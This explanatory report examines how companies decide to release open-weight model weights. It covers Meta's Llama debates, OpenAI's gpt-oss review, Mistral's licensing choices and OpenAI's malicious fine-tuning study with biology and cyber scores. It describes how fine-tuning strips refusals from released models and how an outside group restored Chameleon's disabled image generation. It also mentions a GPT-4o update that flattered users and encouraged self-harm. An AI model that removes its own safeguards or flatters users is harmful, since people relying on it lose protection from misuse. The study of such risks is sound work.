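# How AI developers internally decide to release open-weight models

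## What a company decides when it releases a model's weights

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone may download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. Anyone who has them can run and change the model without asking the company that made it. According to Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4*, the download for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion weights, is 865 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive.

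Most people use AI models through hosted access, where the model runs on computers the company controls and users send it requests through a website, an app or a programming interface. The company can filter those requests, monitor for misuse and close accounts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale of access that runs from models nobody outside the company can use, through hosted models, some of which customers can train further, to weights anyone can download, and finally to weights published with the training data and code. Few companies release all three, so "open-weight" usually describes downloadable models better than the more common term "open source".

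A company that releases a model's weights also chooses a licence for them. OpenAI put its open models under Apache 2.0, which allows nearly any use, while Meta attached restrictions to its Llama models. Restrictions are hard to enforce once the weights are public. For example, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military users worked with Meta's models although the licence forbade it.

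Publishing a model's weights lets a hospital run the model on its own machines and keep its records there, and lets a small developer adapt it to a language that the large companies neglect. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the Chinese company DeepSeek let independent safety researchers study a model close to the best of its day by publishing R1. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which keeps its own leading models closed, calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

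It is hard to tell which models are too dangerous to release. In mid-2025 Özcan and colleagues found no common industry standard for when a company should publish an advanced model's weights. One company can do minimal testing and then publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. People inside each company make the decision, and they are usually also responsible for the company's commercial success.

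### The same request, hosted and downloaded

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write a program that locks a hospital's files until the hospital pays. On a hosted service, a filter may block the request before it reaches the model. If the request gets through, the model will probably refuse, because its developer trained it to. A second filter can block a harmful answer before the user sees it, and a monitoring system can flag the account for closure. These measures against misuse are called safeguards. The tendency to refuse is stored in the model's weights, while the filters and monitoring system run outside the model.

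Now the same person downloads the weights and runs them on a rented computer. The filters and monitoring are gone because they ran on the company's servers. The model still refuses, so the person fine-tunes it (trains the finished model further to change its behaviour or skills) on examples of harmful questions followed by helpful answers. The model then writes the program, as well as its abilities allow. This can be very cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing.

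### What changes for the reviewer

The filters a company runs on its hosted models don't apply to copies that other people run from released weights. A company can publish filters alongside a model, and Casper and colleagues think this is worthwhile, but anyone who runs the model can switch them off with no effort. OpenAI does not serve gpt-oss, its pair of open-weight models from August 2025, in ChatGPT or through its own API. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had avoided its usual term, "system card", because other people would build and maintain the systems around these models. It said some of those people would need to add their own safeguards to match those built into its hosted products.

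Reviewers of an open-weight release have to judge the model on its own and assume that some users will run it without safeguards, whereas reviewers of a hosted launch can take filters, monitoring and account bans into account. After an open release, the company also can no longer see how people use the model, so it may never learn if the reviewers were wrong.

A model still refuses some requests after its weights are released, but users can remove those refusals. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers have also stripped safeguards from hosted models by fine-tuning them, which some companies let customers do on the company's servers. But the company can watch what those customers do and withdraw the service. It can do neither with open weights, and thousands of open-weight text models now circulate in versions that users fine-tuned specifically to disable the safeguards. *Estimating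 Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's study of what an attacker could do with gpt-oss, assumes that someone could disable that model's safeguards in the same way. Users can also weaken a model's refusals by accident while fine-tuning it for a harmless purpose.

Reviewers can learn only a limited amount from a refusal rate, because it describes the model as the company released it. When the French company Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4 in October 2026, it reported that the model refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests on average, the highest rate it had measured among open models. That rate matters for the many users who will never alter the model, but hardly at all for a determined attacker, who will begin by training the refusals away. To assess what such an attacker could do, the reviewer needs to know what the model is capable of when it refuses nothing. Companies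 try to find out through malicious fine-tuning, a test in which the developer attacks its own model. The method is new, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists rigorously estimating worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering as an unsolved problem.

A reviewer who finds a dangerous capability at this point has few options besides holding the model back, because safeguards added to a finished model are the easiest to remove. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data can work about ten times better against hostile fine-tuning, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, though it may also remove useful abilities. Casper and colleagues mention an attempt on gpt-oss that did not work. The developer also has to filter the data before training, long before the release review.

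The last difference is that nobody can recall published weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it hosted, and outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and likely to encourage self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading more than three million times a month. If a similar fault had been found in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have made anyone switch to it.

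Deleting the official copy helps a little. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is a real obstacle to casual users, but motivated ones will find another copy. Other copies are often easy to find. For example, Thinking Machines, an American start-up, published a model named Inkling in July 2026, and an unconnected operator keeps a copy called *Inkling – Independent Apache 2.0 Mirror* on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. The licence permits such copies, and the operator made this one with the site's own copying function.

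A developer can approve a hosted launch provisionally and use monitoring to catch what testing missed. A decision to release weights has to remain sound when people attack those same weights years later with better methods and cheaper computing. A decision to wait can be reversed. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (Thinking Machines, 2026) argues that a model held back today may become less risky as defences improve, and that developers should widen access in stages.

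Companies differ in whether they offer hosted access to a model before releasing its weights. DeepSeek opened hosted access to its V4 models and published their weights on the same day. Mistral offered Large 4 as a hosted preview first. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) describes a plan for about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities. Mistral kept training the model during those weeks, and its score on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, rose from 28% to 41%. The model that the public could download was noticeably more capable than the one the first preview users had tried, so their experience was an imperfect guide to its risks.

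### From proposal to disclosure

A decision to publish weights passes through five steps, though companies do not always keep them apart:

1. Someone in the company proposes the release.
2. Staff, sometimes with outside help, test the candidate model.
3. They compare the results with a standard.
4. Someone with the authority to do so gives the sign-off, the formal approval without which the release may not go ahead.
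5. The company discloses what it did, usually in a model card, a document that describes the model and reports tests.

In deciding whether to release gpt-oss, OpenAI used the standard in its Preparedness Framework, its published policy on severe risks. The framework sets risk thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which OpenAI must add safeguards or withhold the model. By OpenAI's account, staff tested gpt-oss-120b unmodified and found it below the "High" threshold in all three areas the framework tracks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. They then fine-tuned it in the first two areas, as an attacker might. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews such evidence and advises OpenAI's leadership, concluded that even this version fell short of "High".

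OpenAI also asked whether the release would advance the biological capabilities of open models. OpenAI concluded that it would not, because on most of the tests at least one existing open model scored close to the attacked version of gpt-oss. This question concerns marginal risk, the risk that a release adds, given what people can already do with existing models and tools.

Because Inkling was not among the most capable models in the world, Thinking Machines mainly considered whether releasing its weights would add material risk beyond what other open-weight models already posed. The company also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, might make harmful abilities easier to obtain. It concluded that added risk was unlikely, and published this reasoning on 31 July 2026, sixteen days after the weights.

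Özcan and colleagues observed that Meta released Llama 4 in 2025 without publishing an assessment of the model against Meta's own safety framework. The framework did not commit Meta to publishing one.

### The main releases

At the start of 2026 the best closed models led the best open ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks, according to estimates in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Companies are thus deciding whether to give away models that would have ranked among the best anywhere not long before. The releases that matter most for how they decide are these:

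- **24 February 2023.** Meta offered the first Llama to researchers, case by case and for non-commercial use. Copies leaked onto the internet about a week later.
- **18 July 2023.** Meta released Llama 2 to anyone who accepted its licence, including most businesses.
- **27 September 2023.** Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B.
- **18 April 2024.** Meta released Llama 3.
- **23 and 24 July 2024.** Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, and Mistral followed a day later with Mistral Large 2. The sequence comes from Willison, in *Mistral Large 2*, who noted that Mistral's licence allowed only research and non-commercial use of the weights.
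- **5 April 2025.** Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, the last of the Llama family.
- **5 August 2025.** OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019.
- **2 December 2025.** Mistral (2025) released Mistral Large 3 under Apache 2.0.
- **24 April 2026.** DeepSeek (2026) released a preview of V4 in two sizes, Pro and Flash.
- **15 July 2026.** Thinking Machines released Inkling with full weights, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Inkling-Small followed by the end of the month.
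- **October 2026.** Mistral opened the hosted preview of Mistral Large 4 on 6 October. The weights were out by 29 October, the date of the report by Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

### Where public knowledge comes from

Companies make these decisions in private, and outsiders reconstruct them from sources that vary in quality. A safety framework shows what standard a company publicly promised to apply, and anyone can compare a later release with that standard, but the framework is not evidence that the company kept its promise. Özcan and colleagues concluded that outsiders had no way to verify whether companies carry out their frameworks or whether the frameworks work.

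A model card is more direct evidence of what happened, because the company reports specific tests and results in it. But the company also chose the tests and decided what to leave out. When it reports that an internal group reviewed the evidence, readers learn that the review took place and what it concluded, but usually little about how thorough it was. If a card doesn't mention a test, the company may still have run it without publishing the results.

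Reports by outside reviewers carry more weight, especially when the reviewers write and publish them themselves. Thinking Machines named the four organisations that tested Inkling before release: Scale AI examined general misuse, Handshake AI examined conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI examined weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research looked for signs that the model might scheme or sabotage. Naming the testers makes a claim easier to check, but readers still have to trust the company's summary of what they found. An independent report can confirm results for the version and areas the reviewers had access to, but it rarely explains why the company's leaders approved the release. Open weights also let anyone repeat the company's measurements without its permission, but only after the release.

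The public depends on journalists and former staff to learn what happened in the meetings, such as who pressed for a release date or who objected. Reporters often rely on anonymous sources, whose position and motives readers cannot judge. Former employees know their own part of the process first-hand, but they may have left before the decision or on bad terms. Either kind of account is much stronger when it is supported by an internal document or by someone with different interests.

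Claims from rivals need similar care. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out that companies with closed models stand to gain from tighter scrutiny of open ones, and Amodei, who warned that nobody can withdraw published weights, heads such a company. His interest matters little on this point, because OpenAI and Thinking Machines wrote the same about models whose weights they were releasing themselves.

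## Who proposes an open release, and for what commercial reasons

Meta's decision to release Llama 2 openly is better documented than most such decisions because several people involved have described it to journalists. Researchers pushed for the release, other executives objected, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive and controlling shareholder, settled the argument. Two earlier releases that had gone badly shaped each side's fears.

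### Galactica and the first Llama

Meta's AI research lab, FAIR, regularly published its work. When Zuckerberg recruited Yann LeCun to run the lab in 2013, LeCun asked before accepting whether the company would open-source its research. According to *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024), Zuckerberg told him not to worry because the company already open-sourced its platform software.

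In November 2022 FAIR released Galactica, a language model trained on scientific material that included 48 million papers, along with a public demo. The demo generated citations to papers that did not exist and text about the benefits of eating crushed glass. Meta took the demo down after three days, but anyone could still get the model's code, as Snoswell and Burgess (2022) noted in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*. Joelle Pineau, who led FAIR, told VentureBeat a year later that Meta had misjudged what people would expect from a research project and should have published a guide to responsible use.

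FAIR's scientists in Paris had another model, called Genesis, nearly ready. Meta's legal and policy teams resisted their request to release it openly, according to The New York Times (2023), which cited five people familiar with the discussions. The teams reminded Zuckerberg of the years of criticism over hate speech and misinformation on Facebook, and argued that Meta would be blamed if people misused the model. Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, warned him that open release could attract regulators who were already pursuing the company. Meta was behind OpenAI, which had just released ChatGPT, and LeCun argued that outside researchers would improve Meta's technology much faster than Meta could by itself.

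Meta renamed the model LLaMA and in February 2023 released it only to approved researchers. LeCun attributed the caution to the response to Galactica, after which, he said, "people threw vitriol at our face". The New York Times reported that 4,000 researchers received the model. Requests soon passed 100,000.

The restrictions lasted a week. On 3 March, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, someone uploaded the model to the message board 4chan, and copies spread from there. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted it. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, later told Goldman that the attempt to contain the model "felt a bit like Swiss cheese".

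On 6 June two senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Zuckerberg about the leak. Their letter (U.S. Senate, 2023) said that Meta appeared not to have meaningfully assessed the risks, although it should have known that the weights would spread. As an example, the senators said that ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son in need of money, while LLaMA wrote it. They asked whom Meta had consulted, how it had reached its decision, and whether it had any policy on when a model should not be available to the public.

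The senators relied on Meta's published documents, which described little testing beyond some measurements of bias. Their letter is good evidence of how little Meta had disclosed, but less so of what its staff had considered. The New York Times's account suggests that Meta's lawyers, at least, had raised the danger of misuse before the release. VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to an "open science-based approach".

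That October, in a statement for the British government's AI Safety Summit, Meta (2023) partly addressed the senators' question about policy. It wrote that "not every model or technology is appropriate for open source licences", but gave no test for deciding which ones are.

### The argument over Llama 2

The leak also showed Meta's leaders how many people wanted the model. Developers and researchers wrote to Zuckerberg, LeCun and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer. With an open model, a law firm, for instance, could train its own version for legal work and own the result. LeCun told Goldman that people were saying Meta could create "an entire industry, like a new internet". These messages led to weekly calls about whether the next model should be open.

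LeCun described the calls again in June 2026, after he had left Meta, in a conversation at the VivaTech trade fair in Paris (video on Dailymotion). He said that Zuckerberg and about 40 Meta leaders debated the question every week, and that he and Bosworth had argued "vehemently" for release. According to Goldman, Pineau also supported release.

LeCun and Pineau believed that outside developers would help improve an open Llama 2 faster and at lower cost. LeCun also had a political reason. He expected people to do most things online through AI assistants one day, and he told Fast Company Middle East, in *Why Meta's Yann LeCun isn't buying the AI doomer narrative*, that such systems should be open and transparent because so much would depend on them. He accepted that some people would abuse the model.

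Goldman reports the objections of unnamed executives who opposed releasing Llama 2. Some asked how Meta could ever charge for a product that customers had become used to getting free. Others worried about legal consequences if someone used the model for a hacking spree. This second objection was the closest to a safety concern, but it was about Meta's liability. The accounts do not describe the executives weighing test results or asking what the model would enable an attacker to do.

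Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI group, recalled that Zuckerberg consulted people who were for, against and undecided. LeCun says Zuckerberg then made the decision himself. In 2024 LeCun quoted him as saying, "Okay, we're just going to do it." In 2026 LeCun recalled that Zuckerberg said Meta would open-source Llama 2 and added, "Tell me how." The two versions agree in substance, but both come from LeCun, who had advocated open release, so the second doesn't independently support the first. Al-Dahle's recollection is consistent with LeCun's account.

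If the 2026 wording is roughly right, Zuckerberg decided to release the model before he decided how. The model may already have been tested by then. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), Meta's paper on the model, describes several months of red-teaming, in which more than 350 employees, contractors and outside vendors' staff tried to provoke harmful answers. This work must have overlapped with the executives' debate, but it is unclear whether any of its results reached the weekly calls.

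Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023. In a Facebook post that day, quoted by Fortune (2023), Zuckerberg gave one main reason: "it would unlock more progress if the ecosystem were more open".

### What Meta stood to gain

In July 2024, as Meta released Llama 3.1, Zuckerberg published an essay arguing that open models would win and setting out the business case more fully than he had a year earlier. His first concern was that Meta's AI products might come to depend on a competitor's closed model. Meta already reached most of its users through phones whose app stores belong to Apple and Google, and he resented the rules these companies had imposed on its products.

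He also expected that if many developers built on Llama, they would make tools for it and find cheaper ways to run it, which Meta could then use. He cited Meta's data-centre designs, which the company had published and suppliers had then adopted, lowering Meta's costs. He thought Meta would give up little of its lead by releasing one model, because competitors would soon match it anyway.

The last part of the argument concerned revenue. OpenAI and Google sell access to their models, so a good free model hurts them. Meta makes its money from advertising, and Zuckerberg wrote that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue, sustainability, or ability to invest in research". Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, thought the main purpose was to prevent a monopoly. He told Goldman that Zuckerberg did not want one or two companies to control all access to AI, and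 that giving the technology away was a way to stop this. Llama 2's licence is consistent with that view. It did not let companies with more than 700 million monthly users use the model freely, a clause that Goldman says Meta aimed mainly at its large competitors.

Abhishek Nagaraj, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, called Meta's reasons for releasing Llama openly "the big puzzle" and thought the policy hard to justify on purely economic grounds. Meta was then expecting to spend up to $40 billion on capital investment in 2024, much of it for AI. Shweta Khajuria, an analyst at Wolfe Research, thought that openness had let Meta catch up sooner and would help it hire. Any returns from the policy would appear in Meta's other products, where it is hard to tell how much Llama contributed.

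The argument also held only if Meta did not want to sell access to its models and believed that competitors would gain little from seeing them. By the end of 2025, both conditions were in doubt.

### OpenAI changes its mind

OpenAI sells access to its language models, and for years it kept them closed. In March 2023 its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told *The Verge* that the company had been wrong to share its research so openly, because powerful AI would be too dangerous to give away. He also acknowledged that competition was a reason for secrecy.

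OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a quite different view in a Reddit Q&A on 31 January 2025. DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model eleven days earlier, and many developers were trying it. Altman wrote that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open releases and needed a new open-source strategy. He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that a new strategy was not its highest priority.

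Two months later, on 31 March, Altman announced that OpenAI would release an open-weight model with reasoning abilities "in the coming months". He said the company had been thinking about it for a long time, but other priorities had come first. OpenAI would assess the model under its Preparedness Framework, as it did with its other models, and do extra work because users could modify it. The company also asked developers what they wanted from the model. OpenAI thus committed publicly to the release before the safety review, which would have made a later refusal embarrassing.

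OpenAI then postponed the model twice. On 10 June Altman said that it would arrive later in the summer because the research team had done something unexpected that was worth the wait. On 11 July, with the release planned for the following week, he postponed it again and gave no new date. He said that OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, and pointed out that nobody could take the weights back once they were out. Aidan Clark, who led the work on the open model, wrote that it was very capable but that OpenAI's bar for an open release was high.

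OpenAI published gpt-oss on 5 August, 25 days after the second postponement. The reasons it gave at launch resembled Meta's, but it placed more weight on national competition. It said that developers could combine open models with its hosted ones, that organisations with little money or strict data rules could use them, and that the world should be able to build on American open models. The last reason made more sense after DeepSeek's success than before. OpenAI also limited the commercial risk by continuing to sell more capable models, including GPT-5, which it launched two days after gpt-oss with hosted access only.

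At OpenAI, Altman, the chief executive, publicly proposed the release, whereas at Meta the researchers had to persuade their chief executive. Altman's remark that colleagues disagreed is the main public sign of an internal argument at OpenAI. No account of that argument is as detailed as LeCun's account of the Llama 2 calls, so it is hard to say whether the dissenters worried about misuse, sales or something else.

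### How Mistral divides its models

Mistral has to earn money from its models because it has neither Meta's advertising income nor OpenAI's hundreds of millions of users. It also has to stay known for openness, which is how it first attracted developers. It therefore gives some models away and charges for others, and it has several times changed which kinds of models it gives away.

In December 2023, Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B under Apache 2.0 but offered a stronger model, Mistral Medium, only through its paid API. The first Mistral Large followed in February 2024, again without public weights, together with a distribution deal with Microsoft. Mistral Large 2's weights were public but licensed only for research, so a business that wanted to run it commercially had to buy a separate licence. These terms let outsiders inspect a model while the company still collects revenue from it.

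For a while, small models were generally free and large ones cost money. In June 2025, for example, Mistral published the weights of its reasoning model Magistral Small and kept Magistral Medium for paying customers. Size no longer determined which models were open by December 2025, when Mistral released Mistral Large 3, its largest model at the time, under Apache 2.0, while Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, remained a paid product. Mistral can still charge customers for running an open model, adapting it to their data or installing it on their own machines, so it loses only some sales by publishing the weights.

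This division between open and closed models is based on what customers will pay for, and a safety reviewer would probably divide them differently. The most capable model needs the most scrutiny, so a company that keeps its best model closed for commercial reasons also reduces the risk of misuse. When the commercial reasons change, that protection ends unless a separate rule on risk replaces it.

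### Meta's retreat from openness

In late 2024 Meta still described openness as a matter of principle. Manohar Paluri, a vice president in its generative AI group, told a conference that December that AI would progress only "if we go the open route" (Fortune, 2024). Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 to a disappointing reception, and over the following months Zuckerberg hired researchers at high pay for a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

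On 30 July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg published a letter on what he called personal superintelligence. He wrote that it would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. Fortune (2025) contrasted the letter with his essay of the year before, in which he wrote that "open-source is necessary for a positive AI future".

The letter gave safety as the reason for caution. Speaking to investors the same day, Zuckerberg gave other reasons, saying that some models were becoming too large for most outsiders to use and that Meta had to ask whether sharing them would mainly help its competitors. He also said that Meta had never published everything and would go on releasing some models. These reasons are compatible with the one in the letter, but in giving them Zuckerberg dropped an assumption on which the 2024 essay relied, that competitors would gain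 little.

Bloomberg's *Inside Meta's Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* reported in December 2025 that Zuckerberg was steering Meta towards a model that customers would pay to use. Unnamed people familiar with the plans said that a model code-named Avocado, due in the spring, might be closed so that Meta could sell access to it. Selling access would give Meta the same reason as OpenAI to keep its best weights private.

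Meta launched Muse Spark, the first language model from the new group, in April 2026. It offered the model through its own app and website and did not publish the weights, though it said it hoped to open later versions. Llama 4, released a year earlier, was then still Meta's most recent large open-weight language model. Meta was still publishing some weights, such as those of SAM 3, a model released in November 2025 that picks out objects in images and video.

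LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025. At VivaTech the following June, he said he had left partly because of talk of being less open and restricting publications. He thought Meta's ethos had changed, and the only explanation he gave was that the field had become competitive. He also said that Chinese companies now occupied almost all of the open-source frontier. He was promoting a new company built on open research at the time, but his account of Meta's direction agrees with Bloomberg's reporting and with how Meta released Muse Spark.

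### Has a risk review ever stopped a release?

Meta trained Llama 2 in four sizes, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion weights, and released three. Meta said in a footnote to the Llama 2 paper that it was delaying the 34-billion-weight version because it had not had enough time to red-team it. The delay covered both the chat model and the base model it was built from.

Meta never released the 34B version of Llama 2. *Llama 2-34B*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's database, still lists the model as closed. What Meta called a delay became permanent, which might suggest that safety review prevented the release.

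The circumstances make that reading doubtful. On the same day, Meta published the more capable 70-billion-weight model, which scored 68.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 62.6% for the 34-billion-weight model. The automated safety tests in the paper don't explain the delay either. The 34-billion chat model gave toxic answers 0.02% of the time, and its truthfulness score was the best of the four. In August 2023 Meta also released Code Llama, a family of programming models that included a 34-billion version built from the same Llama 2 weights, so the public lost little from the original model's absence. The footnote shows that someone at Meta could keep a model out of a launch because its testing was incomplete, but not that anyone found the model dangerous.

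Review delayed the release of gpt-oss. OpenAI approved the release after additional tests and did not report changing the weights because of them. The delay still meant that Altman had to disappoint developers a week before the expected launch. He did not say in his statement who asked for more time. The delay suggests that the people responsible for safety could get more time when they asked for it, or that Altman wanted it himself.

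OpenAI had done something similar with GPT-2 in February 2019, when it withheld the full model because it feared that people would use it to produce misleading text on a large scale, and published only a much smaller version. It then released larger versions in stages, which let it look for misuse before it released the full model that November. By then, it said, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

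The clearer refusals involve models other than the main language models. In June 2023, a month before Llama 2, Meta described Voicebox, a system that could imitate a person's voice from two seconds of audio, but said it would not release the model or its code because of the risk of misuse. A year later it released Chameleon, a model that could originally produce both text and images. After a review, Meta disabled image generation before the release, again citing remaining risks. Within weeks an outside group restored that ability by training the model further on about 6,000 images, and published the result as Anole.

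A developer may also discover a missed review only after release, when it is too late. In April 2024 a team at Microsoft published the weights of WizardLM-2 and withdrew them within about a day. It said it had forgotten to run a toxicity test that Microsoft required. By then other people had copied the weights, and they put them back online.

Companies also abandon models for reasons unrelated to misuse. Meta previewed Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest of its Llama 4 models, in April 2025 and never released it. In May, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that engineers were struggling to improve it enough to justify a launch. An outsider who knew only that the weights were never released might have assumed Meta withheld them out of caution.

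There is no well-documented case of a company announcing a major open-weight language model and then cancelling it because tests found a dangerous capability. The models may have been safe enough, commercial pressure may have prevailed, or reviewers may have stopped some releases before they were announced. A company has little reason to disclose that it dropped an unannounced model, so the known cases probably understate how often a review changes the outcome.

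## How companies test what an attacker could make of the model

Developers of open-weight models have usually estimated the danger of misuse by measuring how often the finished model refuses unsafe requests, as Google did for its Gemma models and Meta did for Llama 3. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI went further with gpt-oss-120b and used malicious fine-tuning.

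The team attacked the model in two areas, biology and cybersecurity. It left out AI self-improvement, the third area in OpenAI's framework, because gpt-oss was far from the "High" threshold there and a little more training seemed unlikely to change that. The team tested a nearly finished version of the model, so the scores differ slightly from those in the model card.

### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

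The imagined attacker knows machine learning, has good software for training models, can collect specialist data and can spend at least $1 million on computing, but can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. According to OpenAI, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. That would cost about $4 million at $2 an hour, so this attacker lacks expertise more than money.

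To play the attacker, the researchers used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, which is better than anything most real attackers have. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes the behaviour that scores well more likely.

OpenAI first removed the model's refusals by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell almost to zero, and it did about as well as before on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. OpenAI calls a model in this state "helpful-only".

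For biology, the researchers then trained the model to search the web while solving problems, because earlier OpenAI models had done much better on biology tests with a browser. They added biology questions from public and internal collections, some prepared with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. Early experiments showed that the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the team also made training material for that skill.

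The cybersecurity training used capture-the-flag exercises, in which a contestant breaks into deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden piece of text. The model practised on 264 of them, on an isolated computer with standard security tools and a web browser. The researchers kept the professional-level exercises for the final test and blocked websites that contained solutions.

### Results in biology

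OpenAI's researchers used four main biology tests:

- **Tacit Knowledge** has multiple-choice questions about things that practitioners know but rarely write down.
- **Gryphon Free Response** asks for long written answers about the stages of a biological attack, which another AI model grades.
- **ProtocolQA** describes a published laboratory procedure containing an error, and what went wrong as a result, and asks for the correction.
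- **TroubleshootingBench** does the same with procedures that scientists had used themselves and that are not available online. OpenAI created it for this study.

The percentages below come from *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, except for the expert scores, some of which are in the model card. OpenAI tested o3, its strongest closed model in the comparison, with its refusals removed and with access to a browser. It tested the other companies' open models without fine-tuning or browsing.

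| Test | Human experts | gpt-oss before | gpt-oss after | OpenAI o3 | Best other open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | 80 | 68.0 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 74.6 (Kimi K2) |
| Gryphon Free Response | about 20 | 0.0 | 71.5 | 72.0 | 76.8 (Qwen3 Thinking) |
| ProtocolQA | 54 | 26.5 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 23.8 (DeepSeek R1-0528) |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4 | 23.0 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 18.4 (DeepSeek R1-0528) |

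Removing gpt-oss's refusals alone raised its score on Gryphon Free Response from 0 to 62.5, most of the total increase to 71.5. The original model already contained the knowledge but refused to give it. A reviewer who looked only at the score of 0 would have concluded that gpt-oss was harmless on these questions.

The other three tests contain mostly harmless questions, which the released model answers, so removing refusals did not raise the scores. On Tacit Knowledge, the browser raised the score by about eight points and the extra biology training added a further 0.3. That training added 2.6 points on ProtocolQA, but the attacked model still scored less than two points above the released one. Several of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

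The attacked model scored about the same as o3 on the first two tests and clearly worse on the two about laboratory errors. Wallace and colleagues write that it beat o3 by one point on Tacit Knowledge, but the scores in the table put o3 ahead by about one point, and the model card also puts o3 first. The discrepancy matters little because the two models were practically tied on that test.

The comparison with other open models is closer. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, almost matched the attacked model on Tacit Knowledge, and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking beat it on Gryphon Free Response. But gpt-oss beat every other open model on TroubleshootingBench by a statistically significant margin, even before the attack. If the release gave the public any new ability in biology, it was probably in working out why an experiment had failed.

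OpenAI did not fine-tune the other open models, so it underestimated how capable an attacker could make them. The researchers reasoned that this mostly favoured gpt-oss, so an open model that still beat it was very likely better. The same bias may have exaggerated gpt-oss's lead on laboratory errors.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. They used Perplexity Deep Research, a search product that appears to run on DeepSeek R1, as a stand-in for R1 with a browser. The attacked version of gpt-oss beat it by 3 to 5 points on three of the tests, which covered work with pathogens, molecular biology and rare specialist knowledge. The fourth test was about problems in virology experiments, and the attacked version scored 36.4% to Perplexity's 44.8%. A version with only its refusals removed scored 42.2% on that test, so the additional training seems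 to have made gpt-oss worse at virology, unless the difference is noise.

### Why ProtocolQA mattered

When OpenAI assessed o3 earlier in 2025, the model scored above the expert baseline on all four biology tests except ProtocolQA. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and reviewed OpenAI's method, inferred that this test could be especially important in deciding whether a model counted as "High". In July 2025, while preparing gpt-oss, OpenAI began treating another product, ChatGPT agent, as "High" in biology. A mistake on ProtocolQA could therefore have affected the whole assessment.

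A mistake in an earlier version of the test made models look better than they were. OpenAI fixed it and retested all the models, this time blocking websites where a model with a browser might find the original procedures.

OpenAI had 19 scientists with doctorates and laboratory experience answer the ProtocolQA questions. Their median score was 42%. OpenAI also gives a stricter baseline of 54%, which it calls the experts' consensus score in the model card and the 80th-percentile score in the research paper. The attacked version of gpt-oss scored 28.2%, far below both.

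One outside reviewer recommended dropping ProtocolQA because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test in the set measured the same ability. TroubleshootingBench partly addresses the reviewer's concern, since its procedures are unpublished and every model, including o3, also scored below the experts on it. But OpenAI compared the models with only 12 experts on 52 questions, so one question changes a score by almost two points.

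### Results in cybersecurity

The cybersecurity training made little difference. On the professional capture-the-flag exercises, which a model passed if at least one of twelve attempts succeeded, gpt-oss scored slightly higher after the training, but the improvement was within the margin of error. The trained version scored three percentage points below o3.

OpenAI also tested whether the models could carry out a complete attack in each of five simulated computer networks. In one, the model had to break into an online shop and move between its machines. No model succeeded without help. Wallace and colleagues suggest that hints led to some successes, but the model card states that no model solved any scenario even with hints.

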